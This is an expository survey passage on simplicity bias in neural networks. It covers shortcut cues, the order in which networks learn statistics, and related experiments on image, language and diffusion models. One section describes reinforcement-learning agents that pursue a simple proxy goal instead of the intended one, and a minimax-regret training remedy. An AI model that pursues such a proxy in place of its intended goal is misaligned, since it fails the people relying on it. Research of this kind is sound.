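In most of the mixtures so far, each example came from one task, and a large enough network could learn every task. Other experiments put two cues into the same example, one simpler and the other more reliable. Both predict the label, so the network can do well by learning only one. Researchers call the simple cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. For example, if a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of its training photographs show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land, the background gives the right answer almost as often as the bird does.

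The two cues agree on most training examples, so training accuracy hardly shows which one the network uses. Researchers test the network on examples where the cues disagree. They can also shuffle one cue among the test examples, so it no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network relied on that cue, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignored it.

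Such data are still a mixture, because either cue works on most examples and only the reliable cue works on the rest. These exceptions serve as a rare task.

### When the simple cue is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, constructed data in which they could measure each cue's complexity by counting the boundaries needed to separate the classes. Their inputs had 50 coordinates. On the first, one class was always positive and the other always negative, so one boundary separated them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five slabs, so separating them took four boundaries. Any one coordinate was enough to classify every example. They also rotated the data at random, which spread each cue across the inputs.

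Shah and colleagues found that networks of several designs used only the simple cue, which was in the first coordinate. Shuffling that coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the other 49 coordinates together, which contained the slabs, changed neither their answers nor their confidence. A wide network still ignored the slabs when there were 249 of them. But when the researchers removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

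Four standard image classifiers also used only the simpler cue, the digit, on images that stacked a handwritten zero on a photograph of a car or a handwritten one on a photograph of a truck. This was true even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

One simple explanation is that the network relies on whichever cue it learns first. Once that cue classifies every example correctly, little loss remains, so there is hardly any gradient towards the other cues. Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network whose data had one linear coordinate and one with three slabs. After a bounded number of steps, the network makes almost no errors, and its weights on the slab coordinate have barely moved. The proof uses a loss that is exactly zero on examples classified by a wide enough margin, so these examples contribute no gradient.

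If this were the whole explanation, a network should still learn a better cue when the simple one leaves some errors. Shah and colleagues tested this by making the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limits it to 95% accuracy. The other coordinates had seven slabs each and still predicted the label perfectly. The networks ignored the slabs anyway and got about 95% of new examples right, while networks trained only on the slabs got 100%. The networks trained on both cues fit between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, more than the linear cue allows, so they presumably memorized many of the exceptions.

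A preference for frequent patterns doesn't easily explain this, since the slab cues were more accurate than the linear one. But each of the slab rule's several parts applies to only some of the examples, so frequency may still contribute.

Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty and kept the most accurate networks, so poor settings probably don't explain why the networks ignored the more complex slabs. Combining several networks or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs didn't make them use the slabs. Teney and colleagues got a network to use the photograph beside a digit by fitting its activation functions, so networks don't always neglect complex cues.

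### How a shortcut slows the reliable cue

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed training in which every batch contains fresh examples, so the network cannot memorize the exceptions. Each input has d coordinates of +1 or −1. The label is the XOR (two-bit parity) of the first two. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share λ of the examples.

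Early in training, a two-layer ReLU network learns both cues, and the weights for each grow exponentially. But the initial gradient towards the XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, the same factor that Abbe and colleagues found for a product of two coordinates, so the shortcut soon dominates. The network then classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. These examples contribute little to the gradient, so the XOR weights, which were already growing slowly, almost stop growing.

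LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the shortcut still dominates after as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR without a shortcut. At that point, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions as d grows. Because the theorem covers training only up to that point, it establishes a delay but doesn't show whether the network would learn the XOR later.

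If λ does not shrink with d, the exceptions eventually matter. A network that uses only the shortcut does best when its confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, so the shortcut stops growing once the network gives its answer a probability of 1 − λ. At that point the network is confidently wrong on the exceptions, and they keep pulling it towards the XOR. In a simplified model with a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

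R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The table gives this rate and the time the XOR weight takes to overtake the shortcut, starting from 0.001.

| Share of exceptions λ | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 571 |

In this model, rarer exceptions delay learning of the reliable cue but never prevent it. Full networks are less predictable. In a simulated run with 100 coordinates and 10% exceptions, the XOR remained suppressed. With a large enough share of exceptions, several neurons began to learn it at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons specialized in the XOR while others kept the shortcut, so the network added the complex solution to the simple one rather than replacing it.

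### What more data changes

LaBonte and Muthukumar gave their networks unlimited data and varied the length of training. Marty and colleagues instead varied the number of training examples, N, and trained a new network for each value of N. Their data came from a mixture of environments, which are sources that differ in how the cues relate to the label.

Their theory measures description length with a two-part code, in which stating a rule costs L bits and encoding the labels with its help costs an average of ℓ bits each. The total length is

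L + Nℓ,

and a learner that minimizes it switches from a simple rule to a complex one at

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

As in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the cost of complexity does not grow with the amount of data.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues had networks classify handwritten digits as at least 5 or below 5. Each digit was red or green. In one environment, red meant "at least 5" and green meant "below 5", and in the other the colors had the opposite meanings.

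In the first scenario, one environment supplied 75% of the images, so color alone predicted the label with 75% accuracy, while the digit's shape predicted it perfectly. With the color shortcut, each label still takes 0.81 bits to encode, whereas with the shape rule it takes none. If the shape rule took 1,000 bits more to describe (an invented value), it would give the shorter total description after about 1,200 images. A more reliable shortcut takes more data to rule out. If color were right 90% of the time, each label would take only 0.47 bits to encode, and the shape rule would need about 2,100 images.

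Their second scenario reverses the effect of more data. The environments were equally common, so color alone did not predict the label, and 15% of the labels did not match the digit's shape. Each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could infer the environment, then combine it with the color to predict the label exactly. This rule predicts the training labels better than shape does, but it fails on watermarks from a new environment. Given the shape, each label still takes 0.61 bits to encode, so if the watermark rule took 5,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it would become the preferred rule after about 8,200 images.

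When a shortcut is available, a network therefore needs a minimum amount of data to learn the robust rule. If there is also a complex cue specific to the training environments, the network learns that cue instead once the data exceed a maximum. Between these limits, simplicity bias keeps the network from relying on the complex cue. The shift at the upper limit resembles the one in the task-diversity experiments, where networks replaced a general solution with one specialized to the training tasks.

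Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on data sets of many sizes and recorded which cue the networks relied on most. The sizes at which this cue changed had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted, across conditions that varied the noise in the cues and the number of watermarks. In the second scenario, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell. The theory predicts an abrupt switch between cues, but the networks changed gradually, probably because a network can rely partly on both.

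Part of this agreement comes from how Marty and colleagues measured complexity. They trained networks on one cue at a time, with growing amounts of data, and added up the excess loss on new examples until each network had learned its cue. A cue is simple by this measure if a network needs few examples to learn it. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each cue alone predicts which one they choose when the cues compete. The result could have been different, but it doesn't show that networks prefer short programs.

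They also stopped each run once the loss had barely improved for three passes through the data. Training could therefore stop on a plateau, before the network had learned the complex cue. The network's reliance on the simple cue might then be only the first stage of learning.

### More data with too little training

*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain fully connected networks) in more than 50,000 training runs. Each cue is the parity of half the bits in a string, and the network must learn which half. Longer strings make a cue harder to learn, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive.

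With one 18-bit cue and 10,000 training steps, a transformer reached 76% accuracy on new strings when it had 8,000 examples, but only 50%, or chance, when it had 80,000. It had failed to fit even the 80,000 training examples, so overfitting was not the cause. With 100,000 steps, it learned the same examples perfectly. Under the two-part code, more data can only favor the complex rule, but the code does not account for the number of training steps.

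One test paired an eight-bit cue that was right 85% of the time with a cue that varied from 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive cue in every condition, even when it was longer. For the transformers, the number of training steps grew with the amount of data. The extreme preference for simple cues that Shah and colleagues saw therefore doesn't hold for all competing cues.

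The simplicity bias reappeared when there were more cues. Five weak cues of two to six bits were each right 60% of the time, and a strong cue of up to 14 bits was always right. If the weak cues' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the transformers fitted about 99.9% of the training set but mostly failed to use the strong cue once it had ten bits or more. When every batch contained new examples, so that the networks could not memorize them, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse than before.

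Surprisingly, the simplest weak cues did the least harm. When the weak cues had two bits each, both kinds of network used the strong cue when it was up to 12 bits long. This may be because shorter weak cues also leave fewer irrelevant bits to search through.

Overall, the transformers performed better with label noise, and the MLPs performed better with long cues. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The transformers were also trained with dropout (randomly disabling units during training) and a penalty on large weights, which both discourage memorization and could explain some of the transformers' tolerance of noise.

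### When one task decides the rule for another

The two rules can also compete within one task while evidence from another task favors one of them. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The network can follow a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the right answer on every question in training. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

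The networks also learned to repeat statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied only these statements. Some had center-embedded clauses, which stand between a subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. Each condition had 50 runs with different random seeds, and every run perfectly answered questions like those in training.

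None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements to copy, but most did when all the copied statements were center-embedded. The questions were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Qin and colleagues argue that center-embedded sentences require a network to match verbs with distant subjects, which is more efficient with a tree structure than with word order. If so, the hierarchical rule would add a lot of complexity for a network trained on questions alone, but little for one that has learned to copy such sentences. The two tasks would then share a mechanism, as in Turner and Barak's networks. Qin and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either rule in the trained networks.

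The mixture also affected how much the runs agreed. When nearly all the statements were of one type, most runs adopted the matching rule. For example, with 99% right-branching statements and 1% center-embedded ones, they reliably learned the linear rule. With more balanced mixtures, some runs settled on the linear rule, others on the hierarchical one, and many on neither. In the runs that settled on neither, accuracy on the questions that separate the rules swung between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, while the training loss and the accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. The rule such a run appears to follow therefore depends on when training stops.

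A mixture also needs variety to produce a stable rule. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded statements fixed and varied the number of different sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With about five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned a general hierarchical rule.

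### Agents and simpler goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and its regret is the difference between the best possible average reward and the average reward it gets. The competing solutions are policies that pursue different goals. In a standard example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" is a simple proxy for "go to the cheese".

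*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. It predicts that agents start with simple, high-regret policies and move to complex, low-regret ones. In the experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese where it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

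This is evidence about which behavior the agent learned first, in one small environment. The corner was also by far the most common location, so the agent may have first learned to go there because of frequency as well as simplicity. It eventually gave up the proxy, but it had evidence against the proxy in about two-thirds of its episodes.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when such episodes are rare. They call a level (one layout of the maze) "distinguishing" if a policy that is best for the proxy can do badly at the true goal. Suppose the total reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. The average reward of an agent that always pursues the proxy is then at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore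 produce this policy, which may fail on most levels if distinguishing levels later become common.

Under the theorem, training can end at the proxy policy but isn't guaranteed to. A policy that finds the cheese everywhere is at least as good by the same standard, so something else must determine which policy the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave that factor out of their model, but simplicity bias is one candidate. In their experiments, agents trained on a fixed distribution of levels did learn the proxy.

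Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the cheese then meets more levels with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that a policy that is near-optimal under this method is also near-optimal on any other distribution of the same levels. Existing training methods only approximate the ideal adversary. They produced more robust agents than ordinary training did, but some of the agents still pursued the proxy. The method raises the frequency of levels where the simple policy fails, without changing any preference for simple policies. This requires a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that is correct on them.

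## Order of learning in language and image models trained on natural data

Nobody designs the cues in ordinary text and photographs, so researchers need another way to rank what a network can learn from them. Many rank input statistics by their order, the number of pixels or words each statistic combines. The distributional simplicity bias is the claim that, during training, networks use averages first, then pairwise statistics, then higher-order ones.

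### Statistics of increasing order

Suppose a model is trained only on the text "the cat sat on the mat because the cat was tired", which has eleven words, eight of them different. An n-gram is a run of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. The table shows what such models predict after "because the cat".

| Model | Words it uses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
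| Unigram | none | "the" 27%, "cat" 18%, each of the other six words 9% |
| Bigram | "cat" | "sat" 50%, "was" 50% |
| Trigram | "the cat" | "sat" 50%, "was" 50% |
| 4-gram | "because the cat" | "was" 100% |

Some relations span longer distances. In "the keys that she left on the table are", the verb agrees with a noun seven words earlier, so an n-gram model can capture the agreement only if n is at least 8.

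The first statistics a language model learns from real text already lower its loss substantially. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reports that on the Pile, a large public collection of text, the best unigram predictor has a loss of 2.89 bits per byte and the best bigram predictor has a loss of 2.04.

The same ranking applies to images. First-order statistics include the average brightness of each pixel, and second-order statistics describe how the brightness of two pixels varies together. The 2024 paper proves that n-gram frequencies are quantities of the same kind. If each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is, the average of one entry is the frequency of a word at that position, and the average product of two entries from neighboring positions is the frequency of a bigram.

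It also gives an informal argument, plausible but unproven, that networks should learn low-order statistics first. We can write the expected loss as a sum whose term of order k is a statistic of order k times a kth derivative of the loss, divided by k!, which is 2 for pairs and 24 for groups of four. This division should keep the high-order terms small in an untrained network, and training then enlarges them.

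### Images that keep only some of the statistics

Refinetti and colleagues proposed the distributional claim in 2023 and tested it on image classifiers as well as on the single neuron described earlier. They trained a ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and, from the same starting weights, on three imitations of the dataset. The first imitation drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with the right averages and pairwise correlations, but none of the higher-order structure of photographs. Generative models produced the other two, which looked increasingly realistic. When tested on real photographs, the network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on the originals for about the first 50 steps of training. The networks trained on the other two imitations matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

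Two networks with equal accuracy may make different decisions. Only the Gaussian images have a definite cut-off in the order of their statistics, so the two longer times reflect how realistic the images were overall.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. One test edited the images of one class so that their averages and pairwise correlations matched those of another class. A network that relies on these statistics should assign the edited images to the second class. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one modern classifier assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the second class, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

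A second test used synthetic images that matched the low-order statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels. It peaked later, and higher, on images that also matched the pairwise correlations. On some data sets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on the first kind of synthetic image than on real images.

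Later in training, accuracy on the synthetic images fell, often below chance. Early on, the network classifies by averages and correlations, which a synthetic CIFAR-10 airplane shares with real airplanes even though it looks nothing like one. A trained network also depends on higher-order structure, which the synthetic image lacks. The fall therefore shows that low-order statistics are no longer sufficient, but not that the network has stopped using them. Accuracy hardly fell for handwritten digits, where the synthetic images are recognizable.

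### The answer that ignores the input

Networks can also reduce their loss without using the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks first move towards the best constant output. With a squared-error loss, this is the average of the targets. Linear networks and convolutional image classifiers gave nearly the same output for every input before they began to distinguish between inputs.

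Rubruck and colleagues explain the constant answer by extending the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which a linear network learns the strongest mode first. Many networks have bias terms, parameters that add a fixed amount whatever the input is. A bias term acts like an extra input that always equals 1. It strengthens the mode that links the average input to the average output, raising its strength from s to √(s² + 1), even if the bias starts at zero. Rubruck and colleagues proved that linear networks with bias terms learn this mode first if the data have a certain symmetry, which natural data do not strictly have. They also found the constant answer in networks without bias terms, where correlations among the inputs produced it. People who learned a similar task over three days showed signs of it too.

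In a mixture, the frequent tasks dominate the constant answer. If the average target on task k is ȳₖ, the best constant under squared error is

Σₖ πₖȳₖ.

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the examples and its targets average 0, while a second task makes up the other 1% and its answer is always 1. The best constant output for the mixture is 0.01, which is far from the rare task's answer. "Always answer 1" is a very simple rule, but the network must learn to recognize the rare task before it can apply the rule only to that task's examples.

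For a model that predicts the next word, the best constant answer is the unigram distribution. Language models should therefore start with word frequencies.

### From word frequencies to longer contexts

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* confirmed this in tests on synthetic data for the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers sampled long sequences from unigram and bigram models of the Pile and measured Pythia's loss on them during training. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram sequences than for bigram sequences, and then rose until about step 1,024, much as the image results would suggest.

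After that, the loss fell again in the larger models. The paper's hypothesis is that these models use in-context learning to adapt to the strange text as they process it. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was about the same throughout a sequence, but later in training it declined from the beginning of a sequence to the end. If the hypothesis is right, the larger models do well on bigram text for different reasons early and late in training. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

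N-grams cover only neighboring words. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, instead limited how many words could interact, wherever they stood in the text. They used an attention network in which n layers capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 words, so two, four and six layers gave limits of 3, 9 and 33. They trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and used them to resample the words of 620 texts. With a limit of 3, the resampled texts were locally plausible at best, for example "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

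They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the altered ones. The losses on all versions fell together until about step 6,000. The loss on the version limited to 3 words hardly changed after step 10,000. The loss on the version limited to 9 words levelled off after about 30,000 steps, and the loss on the version limited to 33 words was still falling at step 100,000. In a small model that predicts the next word, the loss on the low-order versions levelled off within 500 steps, while the loss on the others kept falling.

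This is evidence that the order of learning extends well beyond pairs. However, a six-layer network may also imitate the low-order statistics better than a two-layer one, so the versions may differ in more than the size of the interactions. Rende and colleagues can't rule out that their sampling left some correlations in the altered texts.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For nearly 78,000 words in sentences that did not appear in the training data, they compared each model's log-probabilities with those of n-gram models. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for each longer n-gram in turn, up to five words. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell,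 most of all in large models.

They also predicted the models' log-probabilities from a word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the point in training when unigrams mattered most, these three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance. The share then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models. Throughout training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics alone would predict. The fit declined most in the largest models, when they were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so they had probably begun to use more complex cues.

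The timing is hard to explain if the crossover depends on the amount of data. Models that read about half a million tokens per step generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which read about two million. If the number of tokens determined the timing, the models reading fewer tokens per step should have needed more steps. But the two groups were also trained on different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 to 169 million parameters, and saw only about two billion tokens.

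### A bigram model inside a larger one

A model's predictions may become less like bigram predictions because training removes the bigram computation or because it adds something else. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the computation inside Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters. They left the trained weights unchanged and searched for a small set to keep, so that the model would predict like a bigram model with all its other weights set to zero. (They always kept the parameters that translate between tokens and the model's internal activations.)

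About 10 million parameters were enough to approximate a bigram model's predictions, regardless of the size of the full model. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, predictions made with 0.17% of the parameters had a correlation of 0.959 with those of the bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The first layer contained the largest share of these parameters.

The best subnetwork appeared at about step 4,000 of training, more than two thousand steps after the full model most resembled a bigram model. The subnetwork then became slightly harder to isolate. For a subnetwork of 500,000 parameters, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the same parameters for subtler predictions.

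The search can find rough bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, so the subnetworks it finds are partly a product of the search. Removing them from trained models severely damages performance, which is better evidence that the models use them. The simple solution thus seems to survive as part of the complex one. This fits the greedy account, in which further training adds to a useful circuit and rarely replaces it.

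### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, learn in a similar order. During training, they learn to predict the noise added to images. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a standard diffusion model on grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian imitations with the same averages and pairwise correlations. After that, it did better on the real images. They saw the same sequence with face photographs.

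They also analyzed a simple denoiser with one hidden unit. Its inputs have d coordinates and look like noise except along two hidden directions. Along the first, the inputs have a higher variance than in other directions, which pairwise statistics can detect. Along the second, they cluster around two values but have the same variance as the noise, so only statistics of order four or higher reveal this direction.

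Let α measure how closely the network's weights match a hidden direction, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). With random starting weights, α is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. If k is the lowest order of statistics that reveals the direction and that the network can use, α at first grows at a rate proportional to α^(k−1), which starts at 0.1 for the pairwise direction and 0.001 for the fourth-order one. Slower growth also requires smaller steps, so that the randomness of individual examples doesn't outweigh the signal. Together, these effects give a training time of order d^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, which has the same form as Abbe and colleagues' conjecture about leaps. For d = 100, the fourth-order direction takes on the order of ten thousand times as many steps as the pairwise one.

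Rarity cannot explain this difference, because every example carries information about both directions. If the hidden quantities behind the two directions are correlated, learning the easy direction helps the network find the hard one, as in Abbe and colleagues' staircase target. The network then needs only on the order of d examples for the fourth-order direction as well. The analysis assumes a new example at every step and keeps the length of the weight vector fixed. Bardone and colleagues found that without this constraint on length, training can stay near a trivial solution.

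### Stages in the learning coefficient

None of these studies measured the complexity of the network's weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did so in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* by estimating the LLC throughout training. Their language model was a transformer with two attention layers and about three million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and divided training into five stages at the points where the curve briefly levelled off. They then checked whether the model's behavior or internal structure changed during each stage.

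| Stage | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learns bigram statistics |
| 2 | Begins to use the positions of tokens, and learns common n-grams |
| 3 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 4 | Forms induction heads, and begins to learn from its context |

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "sat" followed "cat" earlier in a text, the head makes "sat" more likely after the next "cat". Induction heads rely on the heads from the third stage, which record what came before each token.

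A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context linear regression with a new task in every sequence. It first learned to give the best answer possible without the context, then learned to use the context, and finally specialized in the kind of data it had seen in training. The first stage resembles the early constant answer.

The LLC curve alone determined the stage boundaries, so it is informative that behavior changed at the same points. Other random seeds gave similar stages. But the trade-off in the free-energy formula can explain only stages in which the LLC rises while the loss falls. If both fall, the new solution is simpler and more accurate, so the formula's leading terms imply that a Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start. The network is also rarely at a minimum during training, so Hoogland and colleagues had to pull the sampler strongly toward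 the network's current weights to get stable estimates.

They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, and the estimated LLC rose smoothly in most of the Pythia models that Urdshals and colleagues examined. Overlapping stages might still produce a smooth curve, but they would be hard to separate with this method.

### What natural data cannot separate

Natural text has no labelled tasks, so researchers choose how to divide it up. They may treat "learning bigrams" as a task, but it has no separate share of the examples. A different division could give a different order of learning.

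Low-order statistics also describe the most frequent patterns, since a phrase can't be more common than any of its words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 100 million possible bigrams and a trillion possible trigrams. A longer context therefore gives the model more patterns to learn and, on average, fewer examples of each.

In text, researchers could compare a common complex task with a rare simple one by measuring when a model learns a common long phrase, such as "at the end of the day", and when it learns a rare pair of words. Averages over many thousands of words, like those of Michaelov and colleagues, do not provide this comparison. Researchers can control frequency by adding invented tasks to the training text, as in the OLMo experiments.

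The results also depend on the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that any explanation of what networks learn from images must include the structure of the images. In photographs, for example, nearby pixels usually have similar brightness except at the edges of objects, so pairwise statistics are informative. On data without such regularities, like the parity of several bits, a network would gain nothing from learning pairwise statistics first.

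By other measures of simplicity, networks can learn the simpler rule later. In the experiments on turning statements into questions, networks tended to learn the linear rule before the hierarchical one, but Qin and colleagues point out that an earlier Bayesian analysis had rated the hierarchical rule as simpler. That analysis therefore does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late, or why some never learn it.

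A smooth loss curve can hide separate steps, as Michaud and colleagues suggested. The loss of Rende and colleagues' next-word model fell smoothly, although the model stopped improving on low-order statistics long before it stopped improving on higher-order ones. *Position* cites similar work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who found sudden improvements in particular skills when they split the loss by type of example.

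Splitting the loss this way works only if the groups match what the model learns separately, and even then it shows only the order of learning. Interventions can provide stronger evidence about causes. *Position* describes a 2024 experiment, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, that changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax. The experiment confirmed that the representation led to a later jump in the model's grammatical ability.
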